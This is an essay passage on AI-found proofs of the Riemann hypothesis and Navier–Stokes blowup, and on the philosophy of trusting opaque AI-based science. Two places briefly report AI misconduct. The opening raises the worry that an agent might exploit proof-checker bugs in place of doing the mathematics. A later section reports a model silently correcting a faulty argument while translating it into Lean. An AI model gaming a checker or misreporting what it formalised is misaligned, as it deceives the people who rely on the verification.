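Buzzard's fourth question had become more pressing during 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote con-leche to rule it out. This checker comes with a formal proof that, if ordinary set theory is sound, it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, which is a guarantee that Gonthier's readers did not have from any checker in 2005.

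### The route of the argument

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician, built an atlas of the proof that links each part of the argument to the code. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, finds one hard estimate about primes, followed by two well-understood steps that turn it into the hypothesis. The estimate concerns sums like this one:

G(x) = Σ Λ(n) × (x/n − 1) − x ln x + (1 + γ)x

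The sum runs over whole numbers n up to x. Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum counts the primes and their powers, with more weight on the small ones, and the other terms subtract the total that mathematicians expect. G(x) therefore measures how far the distribution of the primes differs from the expected one.

There is an exact link between G and the zeros of ζ. Apart from a constant and some tiny terms,

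G(x) = −Σ x^ρ / (ρ(ρ − 1))

where ρ runs over the zeros. Each zero contributes a wave, which swings up and down as x increases and grows like x raised to the real part of ρ. If every real part is ½, the waves together never exceed about 0.046 × √x.

A zero with a real part of 0.7 would add a wave that grows like x^0.7. It would be hard to notice, because a wave also shrinks with the square of the height of its zero in the plane, and computers had already ruled out misplaced zeros up to a height of 3 × 10^12. The extra wave would overtake the others only at around x = 10^118, far beyond any count of primes. The proof excludes such a wave in three steps:

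1. It establishes a ceiling. A certain positive combination of sums like G stays below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, for every x between Y and Y^1.5. There are suitable values of Y beyond any given number.
2. A wave that grows faster than the ceiling would eventually break through it on an upswing. No zero can therefore have a real part above ½.
3. The zeros come in pairs. If ρ is one of them, so is 1 − ρ, and a zero with a real part of 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7. No zero can therefore have a real part below ½ either.

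Number theorists can explain steps 2 and 3 with familiar methods. The second needs more care than this sketch suggests, since other waves might hide the upswing. But Naskręcki reports that Lean's kernel also accepted the two steps separately, with the ceiling as an assumption.

The ceiling is the difficult part. Alpöge compares the idea behind it to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a root that occurs three times as three. If each point in a set is a root m times over, the set has at most d/m points, so building such a polynomial can show that the set is small. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each root occurs 50 times, the set has at most 20 points.

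Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. Claude suggested imitating one with a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. When x is 10^12, the chain has about a million lifts. The proof then uses several deep theories of modern arithmetic to control the result. At the end of November, the written guides still relied on the Lean code for essential parts of this argument and did not explain them.

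### Two weeks of shortening and explaining

The first long guide appeared on 21 November, and a day later it had grown from 164 pages to 265. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had Claude, Codex and Gemini write it. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, which it derives from thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen. The Lean proof is complete, so these gaps are in the explanation and cast no doubt on the theorem. They also show mathematicians what they still have to understand.

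On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of exactly the same five theorems. By the next day it had passed six kernels. It comes in two editions:

| Version | Lines of Lean | Time to read at one line per ten seconds, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | About 17 million | 16 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 | 104 days |
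| Compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 | 26 days |

Most of the original's length was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted. The obstacle to reading it had been time, and in five days that obstacle had nearly gone. But someone can read every line without understanding the argument. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, evidently because its writers thought people would need the extra lines.

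Rubinstein then added another guide, a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in writing a 73-page account that lists the steps taken on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recounts.

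People with Thorne's training are scarce, and this may slow the work more than the length of the code. According to Torres, Filippo Nuccio, another number theorist, observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But each piece of that theory has experts who know it well. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found only existing kinds of mathematics in the proof, and he compares Claude's approach to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis of the code, so the comparison is only suggestive. If he is right, people have to learn how familiar pieces fit together, which should be easier than learning a new theory.

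Someone who can explain a proof should be able to predict which other problems its method will solve and where it will fail. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to families of other number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. The method can evidently be adapted, but Axiom builds AI for mathematics, so its success does not show that a person could have foreseen which changes would work.

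### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's proof of September did come with a paper, and mathematicians learned very little from it. It concerns the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or stickiness, and f is an outside force. The first equation is Newton's law of motion for a small parcel of fluid, and the second means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

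About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of perhaps 6 to 10 million dollars, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The 166-page paper was shorter than many proofs that mathematicians learn from, but James Maynard of Oxford said two weeks later that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could still advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

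Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working towards the same result with Alpöge, and the two released proofs of blowup for several fluid equations at about the same time. Their arguments also came partly from AI, but they extended a method that two people, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. Buckmaster explained the main ideas by telephone to Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Tao (2026) summarized them in one paragraph. One starts with a flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The broad flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates. One then adds a finer ripple, which the first ripple amplifies in turn, and so on. If the first round takes a second and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds finish within two seconds.

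A reader who knows this much can ask sensible questions, such as whether stickiness would smooth out the ripples before they grew. That paragraph doesn't contain enough to verify the theorem, but hardly anyone could have extracted it from 166 pages of verified detail.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a proof of blowup without outside force, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three results by how far people had "digested" them. The Euler proof came first because its authors had written it out for human readers. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its general strategy was clear but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last. Lean had accepted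 all three, so the ranking did not reflect how certain they were.

### A text that differs from the checked proof

In October, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the proof in the text of OpenAI's paper differs in places from the one that Lean accepted. The theorem is still proved, because Lean accepted a proof of it, but readers of the paper cannot assume that Lean checked every step of the argument they are reading.

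They introduce the problem with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Someone tries to prove that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1 by factoring it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. They asked an OpenAI model to translate the faulty argument into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have kept believing the faulty version.

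One of their examples from the Navier–Stokes paper concerns functions F on a flat square whose opposite edges join up. Any smooth F of this kind is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and waves with larger k are finer. At one point the argument has to undo an operation that, up to a constant, multiplies each wave by

(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂

Undoing it means dividing by this number, which can be very small. For k = (5, −2) the number is about 0.071, so the wave becomes 14 times as large. For (12, −5) the factor is 34, and for (29, −12) it is 82. The factor grows in proportion to the size of k, and the proof has to show that the waves still add up to something finite.

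Derivatives provide the control. Each further derivative of F that stays bounded forces the fine waves to be smaller by one more power of |k|. One power pays for the division. Since k ranges over a plane, the number of waves of about the same size also grows with |k|, and adding them all up safely takes more than two further powers. The text uses three, so it needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the answer. The Lean version uses four powers and therefore needs five derivatives:

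| Version | Bound on the first m derivatives of the answer |
|---|---|
| Text | A constant × the largest of the first m + 4 derivatives of F |
| Lean | A constant × the largest of the first m + 5 derivatives of F |

The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F, but it was evidently strong enough for the proof of the final theorem. Another example is an estimate of how pressure acts in a large region of fluid. The two versions have different bounds and different arguments for them, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

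Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's text is correct, but they argue that it needs ordinary peer review because passing Lean's check cannot settle the question. They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst possible texts, so people can still compare one text with one piece of code. GPT-6 Astra identified the difference in under four minutes when they asked it about the estimate with the extra derivative.

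A mismatch matters little to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to those who read the text to learn the method, because they may build on a step that nobody has checked. Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no text. The guides to his proof reintroduce it, because AI models drafted much of them and a fluent explanation of a step may not match the code. Naskręcki's links from each step to the code make such errors easier to catch.

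### Euclid's propositions, proved again

The complaints about OpenAI's paper could reflect the company's haste in releasing it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for a more general cause. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. The models worked in order, and each proof could cite only Euclid's definitions, his assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers then compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

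They measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number at least one cites. For example, if one proof cites A, B, C and D and another cites A, B, E, F and G, they share two of seven sources, so their similarity is 0.29.

| Measure | Heath's Euclid | AI proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to definitions and basic assumptions | 13% | About 40% |
| Citations in all | 1,889 | About 3,575 (Opus), over 4,900 (Fable and GPT-6) |
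| Average length of a proof in words | 314 | 568 (Opus), 702 (Fable), 375 (GPT-6) |
| Average similarity to Heath's proof | – | About 0.37 (Opus) |
| Average similarity between two Opus runs | – | About 0.68 |

The models tended to build each argument from the foundations, whereas Euclid would cite an earlier proposition. They departed from his approach more often on harder propositions. Opus took a different route for 10 per cent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 per cent of those with the longest.

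Some of this difference is less interesting than it looks. Euclid often relies on a definition without mentioning it, whereas the researchers told the models to list everything they used. In about 68 per cent of Opus's proofs, the argument was the same as Euclid's and only the level of detail differed. Two runs of the same model would be expected to resemble each other, although the researchers found that different models were also broadly closer to one another than to Heath. Findings about geometry from 300 BC may not apply well to proofs that use theta lifts.

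The pattern fits a proposal by Letovsky, who suggests that a proof is comprehensible when it is short relative to a library of results that its readers share. Suppose an argument uses the same fact 100 times, and the fact takes 50 lines to prove. Proving it every time takes 5,000 lines, while proving it once and citing it in one line each time takes 150. If readers already know the fact, the citations alone are enough, and they take 100 lines. A model that keeps returning to first principles writes proofs that are long by this measure, even if every step is easy.

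Letovsky's measure also explains why the compact edition of the Riemann proof may not be the easiest to read. It is short for a computer that can retrieve any lemma in Mathlib. A number theorist relies on a different set of theorems, with familiar names and pictures, and would have to look up much of what the code uses. The proposal does not identify which steps matter, which Gómez-Serrano wanted to know. A routine calculation can still take up as many lines of a short proof as the central idea.

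### What an unexplained theorem is good for

People can use the theorem without understanding Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians had already worked out many results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation is true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for primes that relies on the generalised hypothesis. A computer runs a short calculation on the number n with each of the bases 2, 3, 4 and so on. If n is not prime, the calculation will show this for at least one base, and the generalised hypothesis implies that the computer never has to try bases beyond 2 × (ln n)². For a number with 100 digits that is about 106,000 bases, which a computer can check quickly. Since 20 November, people have known that the test works for every n, without having to assume the hypothesis.

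Four days after OpenAI's announcement, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede wrote in *After Math* (2026) that the company had supplied an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, a proof shows people what makes a statement true, in ideas that they can share and use again. The two nearly always went together in the past, because nobody could construct a very complicated chain of steps without first grasping the idea behind it. Machines can, so a proof can now be valid without showing people why the statement is true.

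De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a real solution has to be correct as well as intelligible. Thurston once announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces but gave only incomplete proofs. Two critics complained that such a result could block a field instead of inspiring it, because other mathematicians could not safely build on it and had little to gain from filling in the details.

Part of this disagreement is about what "solution" means. Miller's test requires only that the Riemann hypothesis be true, and for that purpose the hypothesis is as settled as any theorem can be. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, chose them in the hope that solving them would produce new methods, and a proof that nobody can learn from does not fulfil that hope.

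Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made a similar point in a joint statement on 11 September. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and criticised AI companies for treating problem-solving as the goal. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain its results, though the group has no say in how fast the company produces new ones.

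Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) explained how an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem could do harm. Engineers already know well what their fluid simulations can and cannot do, and a proof about blowup would not change those simulations much. The problem was valuable mainly because working on it led people to new ideas. He feared that a solution mostly generated by AI would contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Once the answer is public, nobody can win fame by finding it, and the ideas people would have developed along the way may never appear. Thurston had seen mathematicians leave a field for a similar reason.

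Tao proposes changing what mathematicians reward. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he separates finding a proof from four later stages in which people absorb it: exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalisation. He considers canonicalisation, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable stage. Prizes and jobs go mostly to whoever finds a proof first. That made some sense when proofs were scarce, but it makes much less if machines can produce them in bulk.

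The Riemann proof is an encouraging test of this idea, since within ten days people had shortened, mapped and partly explained it. But it is the most famous result of the year, and its discoverer is eager to help. In October OpenAI had released hundreds of results, most of which its model found from a single prompt. McBurnett, who writes about the Riemann proof, downloaded every Lean proof in that release and checked that they were internally consistent, but admits he understood none of them. Hundreds of mathematicians are unlikely to attend a lecture on each of these results.

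AI may help with the later stages as well. Pavel Etingof, who also consults for Anthropic, and Slava Gerovitch, both of MIT, imagine agents that distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form that people can follow. Tao calls AI's record in exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. In October he proposed an experiment in using AI "to enhance the human understanding of mathematics, rather than substitute for it". *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) concerns Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros that would violate the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Tao asks people to explore the arguments against them through an older problem, instead of asking a machine for another proof.

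András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks AI can enlarge understanding, and his own work offers an example. In 2021 he and Marc Lackenby worked with DeepMind on knots, which are closed loops of string. Mathematicians describe a knot by several kinds of number. One, the signature, comes from algebra, while others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Nobody knew of a close connection between the signature and the geometric numbers. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and its predictions were far better than chance. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and found that the predictions depended almost entirely on three of them.

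Juhász and Lackenby combined the three into a single new quantity, which they called the slope, and guessed a formula relating it to the signature. They then found knots that violated it, saw what those knots had in common, added a term to account for it, and proved the corrected formula themselves. They had used the network's predictions to decide where to look, but the predictions came without reasons and alone would have been one more opaque solution. Because they wrote the proof, they also knew why the first formula had failed.

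## Arguments about the limits of understanding and justified trust

Juhász and Lackenby turned a neural network's unexplained predictions into a theorem that they could prove and explain. Philosophers disagree about whether people could always do this, given enough time. Some think there are limits to what the human mind can understand, in which case people will never be able to explain some machine solutions. Even if there are no such limits, people must decide which solutions to trust while they wait for an explanation.

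### McGinn's case for a ceiling

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, the answer is scientific rather than supernatural, but human minds cannot form the concepts it needs. He called this "cognitive closure". A kind of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory.

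McGinn's argument begins with biology. Each species perceives some properties of the world and misses others, and he thinks the same is true of concepts. A dog, for example, will never learn about electrons. The human brain also evolved, so it would be odd if it had no such limits. McGinn borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor puts McGinn's view more bluntly, saying that perhaps we are just "smart in the wrong way".

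McGinn also conjectures about what the limit is. People understand a thing by breaking it into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, as chemists do with molecules. He claims that conscious states are not built out of brain parts in this way, so people cannot understand them. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that the conjecture has little to do with current cognitive science. They also find it paradoxical, because to be sure that people cannot understand consciousness, McGinn would have to know more about it than his own theory allows.

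### Deutsch's case against one

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, takes the opposite view. As *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reports, he holds that human beings can explain anything that can be explained. He set out his reasons in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, and they amount to this argument:

1. A brain can run any program that a computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
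2. Any advantage that another mind's hardware gives it therefore comes down to speed and memory.
3. People can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. If some concept needed a special piece of brain, an artificial device could compute the signals that this piece sends, and a person could have the device fitted.
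5. So no mind can understand anything that people could not, in principle, come to understand.

The weak point is the step from running a program to understanding it. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that a person with an endless notebook and endless time could compute a certain gigantic number and still not understand the result. Likewise, someone who worked through all of Appel and Haken's cases might still not understand why four colours are enough.

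Deutsch can reply that, besides a longer life, the person needs a better mind, which technology could supply. But another reader pointed out that someone with an enhanced mind might understand a thing and still be unable to explain it to anyone without one. Deutsch's claim could then be true only of people with enhanced minds, and not of people as they are now.

Even if people can explain every result that machines produce, they may not keep up. Suppose that machines produce 300 important unexplained results a year and that specialists can explain 100. The backlog grows by 200 a year and reaches 2,000 after ten years. A result that then joins the end of the queue will wait another 20 years. Deutsch does not rule out such a delay. In *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he says that people have what it takes to create the knowledge they need, but adds, "I don't want to claim that the knowledge will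 be created."

### Notes, tools and other people

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in two senses. It can mean having a true theory of something, or it can mean finding a theory intuitively graspable. McGinn's evidence is that the head spins when people think about consciousness. That is evidence about intuition, and people can have either kind of understanding without the other:

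| | People find the theory graspable | People do not |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and people have it | The circulation of the blood | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| People lack the true theory | Ptolemy's astronomy, which people grasped well although it was false | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

A theory in geometry can be true even if people cannot picture what it describes. Hardly anyone can imagine a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners, edges and faces it has with a pencil. A tesseract is formed by moving a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, in a direction at right angles to all its edges. The starting and finishing cubes have 16 corners in total. They have 24 edges, and the 8 moving corners trace out 8 more, making 32. They have 12 faces, and the 12 moving edges sweep out 12 more, making 24.

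Boudry and his colleagues object that arguments for a limit on human understanding usually concern one unaided brain, whereas people think with writing, mathematics, computers and each other. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists collectively do. Boudry and his colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, adapted to low speeds and weak gravity, could never understand curved space-time. The human brain has changed little since then, yet physicists now use the theory of curved space-time to make satellite navigation work.

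Intuition can also catch up. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the calculation, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. If there is a limit to human understanding, Boudry and his colleagues expect it to slow people down more and more rather than stop them abruptly. They concede that there may eventually be theories that nobody can understand.

This is a good answer to McGinn, because it shows that he has not established a limit on what people can understand, but it helps less with opaque solutions. A physicist who finds quantum mechanics bizarre can still use it to predict what will happen when an experiment changes, and so has an explanation in the sense used here. Nobody has a theory of that kind for KataGo's moves. The physicists who found the Higgs boson could also divide the understanding among themselves, but when a group relies on an opaque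 program, there may be a part of the work that none of them understands.

### Depending on what one cannot check

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before they used neural networks. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all of the work. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) traces the modern debate to Hardwig and explains the choice he posed. Either only the group knows the result, or a single physicist can know it even though trust in colleagues replaces much of the evidence. Hardwig thought that in both cases the trustworthiness of researchers is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

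If he is right, it would be unreasonable to require everyone who uses a result to understand where it came from, since that would rule out most of science. But each piece of the physicists' work had at least one author who understood it and could answer questions about it. Tymoczko's Martian, whose proofs nobody could check, had no colleagues who could explain them.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek dropped the requirement that anyone understand the process. Their computational reliabilism of 2018 asks only that the process be right most of the time. London had defended untransparent medical software on similar grounds. Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence that an opaque process is reliable:

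- Verification and validation. In their usage, engineers verify a simulation by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
- Robustness. Researchers change the assumptions, or use several different models, and see whether the result survives.
- A track record of successes and failures.
- The judgement of experts on the methods and the results.

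This is a fair description of how forecasters came to trust learned weather models. The difficulty lies in the words "most of the time". Suppose a program is right in 99 per cent of ordinary cases and 19 per cent of rare ones, and that one case in twenty is rare. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95

A user who relies on the 95 per cent figure for a rare case will be wrong four times out of five. KataGo had an excellent record until someone trained an opponent to beat it by building rings. Robustness across models can mislead too, because models that learned from the same data may fail on the same cases. All the networks that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones failed on them in the same way. Reliabilism gives people a good reason to trust a program within its tested range, but they also need to know when a case falls outside that range.

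### Koskinen's objection

Koskinen thinks that reliability is not enough, because science depends on trust. Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed, whereas a climber who relies on a rope is only disappointed if it breaks. Scientists need their colleagues to be honest and careful and to make acceptable decisions about risk, such as how many false alarms to tolerate for each tumour that a test catches, and only people can be responsible for these things.

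Instruments used to fit this account easily. A biologist who didn't understand an electron microscope could trust the engineers who did. But Koskinen argues that nobody is in a position to take full responsibility for an opaque AI program, because even its developers cannot fully grasp how it works. She mentions a small, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. With the patch in view, image classifiers labelled almost any photograph a toaster, for reasons that are not entirely clear.

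She also considers whether a scientist and a program could count as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers allow this only if the scientist can monitor how the instrument is working, which an opaque program prevents. Andy Clark drops that condition, but then the scientist is answering for something they cannot oversee.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much of a responsible person. She requires a full understanding of how the system works inside. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He gives two examples:

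- Parents often have no idea why a three-year-old did something, but they are still responsible for the damage.
- Researchers do not fully understand how their own minds reach a conclusion, and may give reasons that they thought of afterwards. If responsibility required transparency, they could not be responsible for their own work.

Peters adds that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies off too lightly, because a company could say that nobody can be held responsible for a product that nobody understands. In his view, the missing piece is a set of rules under which developers record their design decisions and outsiders audit the results.

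Peters is right that people can be responsible for things they do not understand. But in the example of the child, he mixes up two kinds of responsibility, paying for damage and vouching for claims. Paying for a broken window does not make a parent able to vouch for what the child says about the neighbours. Scientists need a colleague to vouch for claims, and a company can accept legal liability for a program without being able to do that. Peters's own standard is also hard to meet. KataGo's developer could monitor and change everything in the program, but three kinds of repair did not make it reliable against new opponents.

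Koskinen's objection has less force when someone can check a program's output separately. Several independent programs checked the Riemann proof that Claude found, so nobody had to vouch for how Claude searched for it. The objection is strongest when the program's answer is the only evidence.

### Sullivan on models and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that people can often learn why something happens from a model they do not understand. She argues that the usual obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence that the model's predictions depend on the same things as the real outcomes, rather than the model's opacity.

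She begins with a model that anyone can understand. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board to represent two groups of people. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays put if at least three are of its own kind, even if the other five are not. Yet after enough moves the board separates into blocks of a single kind.

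Schelling's model is completely transparent, but it shows only how segregation could arise. To explain why a real city is segregated, someone has to show that people there move for the reason the model assumes, rather than because of, say, discrimination by institutions. Researchers did not test this for many years, and then found only limited support. Some ignorance about a model is harmless, though. Nobody needs to know whether Schelling's ran on a computer or a chessboard, or which coin moved when.

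Sullivan applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if they can't tell how it works. When a network finds a pattern without such evidence behind it, they can only guess at what the pattern means.

This explains why a transparent model can teach people nothing about the world. Opacity still matters, because people have to know what a model depends on before they can collect evidence about the link. The pneumonia researchers found the misleading link with asthma only because they could read a different program's rules.

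### What AlphaFold predicts

Protein structure is a good test of all these arguments, because an opaque program, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, now supplies most of the available structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can measure the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this is slow and expensive. By 2020 they had deposited about 170,000 structures in the main public database. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million.

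The version that DeepMind released in 2021 starts from a protein's sequence of amino acids and finds similar sequences in other species, which contain clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a change in the other, so the two tend to vary together across many species. A neural network combines these clues with what it has learned from known structures, then predicts a position for each atom and a confidence score for each part of the chain.

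Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and test how well programs predict them. In 2020, AlphaFold's typical error for the backbone of a protein was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold is reliable for new proteins of the same general kind. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it contends that reliabilism cannot account for this success because nobody can check predictions for proteins whose structures are unknown. Still, the results do not guarantee that any particular prediction is correct. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with laboratory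 data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of them.

AlphaFold does not explain how or why a protein folds. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A protein that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need more than 10^27 years to go through them, but many proteins fold in well under a second. They must follow a much shorter route, which the finished shape does not show. The Nobel Committee wrote in 2024 that AlphaFold's makers had solved a 50-year-old problem, but the problem they solved was predicting the shape.

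### Three claims that cannot all be true

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* turns this situation into a conflict between three claims, each of which looks reasonable:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has tested is not scientific knowledge unless it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
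3. Scientific knowledge cannot be something that no human knows or has any way of finding out.

Biologists use AlphaFold's structures much as they use measured ones, which supports the first claim. For the second, the paper notes that astronomers knew about black holes before photographing one because a well-tested theory predicted them. A good record alone is not enough for knowledge, just as someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose but does not know that the ticket will lose. The third claim seems obvious, because if a sealed box of truths fell from the sky, nobody would call its contents part of science.

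The paper gives up the third claim. It proposes that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of protein folding, and that this principle belongs to science although no human knows it. It follows the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole, even if no individual has it. Bird requires that the knowledge take the form of propositions, that science have ways to filter out errors, and that others be able to use the knowledge in further work.

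AlphaFold's predictions meet these conditions well, but the supposed principle does not obviously meet them. Nobody can state, check or use it except by running the program again. There may also be no such principle in the network. The paper acknowledges that AlphaFold may use shortcuts that have nothing to do with how proteins fold, and leaves that question to others.

It also considers a simpler solution, weakening the second claim so that a prediction can count as knowledge if it comes from enough data by methods that filter out errors. The paper objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which everyone had already accepted. But there may be nothing more to show, in which case people can know the shape of a protein without anyone, human or machine, having a theory of folding.

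### Have the models learned the physics?

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill of the University of Basel published a test of the shortcut hypothesis. They studied programs that predict how a protein binds a small molecule, which is what drug designers most want to know. The programs included AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and three similar systems. One of their test cases was an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. They changed the enzyme's sequence and asked for new predictions:

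- They replaced the amino acids that line the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removed most of what holds ATP in place.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky one, which should block the pocket as well.

A chemist would expect ATP to bind elsewhere or not at all. The programs mostly still placed it in or near the original pocket, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. They had apparently learned where enzymes like this one hold ATP, but not which forces hold it there.

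The test is limited because no natural protein looks like these altered ones, and because the programs have to put the molecule somewhere, since they have no option to predict that it will not bind. It also covers only binding, and for folding there is some evidence on the other side. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes for a protein but withheld the related sequences from other species. Its confidence scores still separated good shapes from bad ones, which suggests that it had learned something about which shapes are physically plausible.

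Both results can be true, and neither shows that the network contains a complete theory. The Basel test is more useful to a drug designer because it shows that the program's good record is a poor guide to its accuracy when a binding site is altered. Some tumours and microbes become resistant to drugs through such changes.

### Messeri and Crockett's warning

People who use these programs may also overestimate what they have learned from them. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, gave this warning in *Nature* in 2024. They fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less", and they describe three illusions:

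- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, because a program predicts it well.
- They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think a tool has no point of view, when it has inherited one from its data and its makers.

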